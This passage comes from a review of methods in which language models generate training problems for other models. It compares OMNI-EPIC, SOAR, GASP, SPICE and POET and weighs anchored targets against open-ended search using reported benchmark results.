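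OMNI-EPIC, the successor that writes environments as code, uses this judgement twice. The language model first proposes a task meant to be interesting, and a second check then compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive. Faldor and colleagues include the second check because the whole archive doesn't fit into the prompt, and because judging an idea is often easier for a model than producing a good one. They compare the process to research, where a scientist takes inspiration from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether the idea is new.

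The second check rejected only one task in the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, so it is unclear how much this judgement contributes. The Craftax experiments in *Dreaming in Code* also suggest that a language model's general knowledge is not enough without information about the learner.

### Fixed targets or free exploration?

Supporters of anchors argue that difficulty alone doesn't make a problem worth practising. SOAR provides some of the clearest evidence, because the teachers it was compared with used the same procedure with a different reward. Bailey and colleagues' proposer also failed to help with the original theorems when it had no target theorem.

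Advocates of open-ended search, notably Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who all helped design POET, object that nobody can know in advance which steps lead to a distant result. Steering toward a fixed target may rule out the steps needed to reach it, because those steps often look irrelevant at the time. In POET, for example, a teacher that judged courses by immediate gains on flat ground might never have chosen the stumps on which the kneeling agent learned to stand up.

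This objection is strongest against rewards that measure only short-term effects. SOAR measures progress after ten training steps, and CompassPlay estimates the effect of a single step. A problem that becomes useful only after the solver has learned several other things would receive little reward from either. SOAR can build on earlier progress by keeping an improved student, but each set of questions still has to produce a gain quickly.

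SOAR also shows that the target problems don't have to determine what the intermediate questions look like. The question sets that improved its student included a muddled problem about the cost of tarpaulins for a garden, which few people would have chosen as preparation for competition mathematics. GASP is more restrictive because each lemma has to be an easier version of a particular goalpost. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer often copies a goalpost's surface details instead of its underlying idea. They also suggest replacing goalposts as the model improves, but haven't tried it.

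Some evidence suggests that anchors narrow what a model learns. When Liu and colleagues gave SPICE only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning. When they added general documents, the scores were 50.6 and 35.0. Yu and colleagues found that human examples from one subject usually helped most in that subject. But targeted practice can also help elsewhere. SOAR's questions for MATH and HARP raised scores on hard problems from a third collection, OlympiadBench, by about 6 and 3 points respectively.

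None of these experiments tests the central claim about distant results. Bailey and colleagues' comparison comes closest, since their proposer without a target ran for millions of outputs. However, they counted only proofs of the original theorems, so they would have missed any other mathematics the solver learned. That proposer also had no archive of earlier discoveries and no reward for novelty, both of which are central to the search that Stanley, Lehman and Clune recommend. A fairer test would give an anchored generator and an open-ended one the same computing power for a long run, then compare them on hard problems that neither had used as targets.
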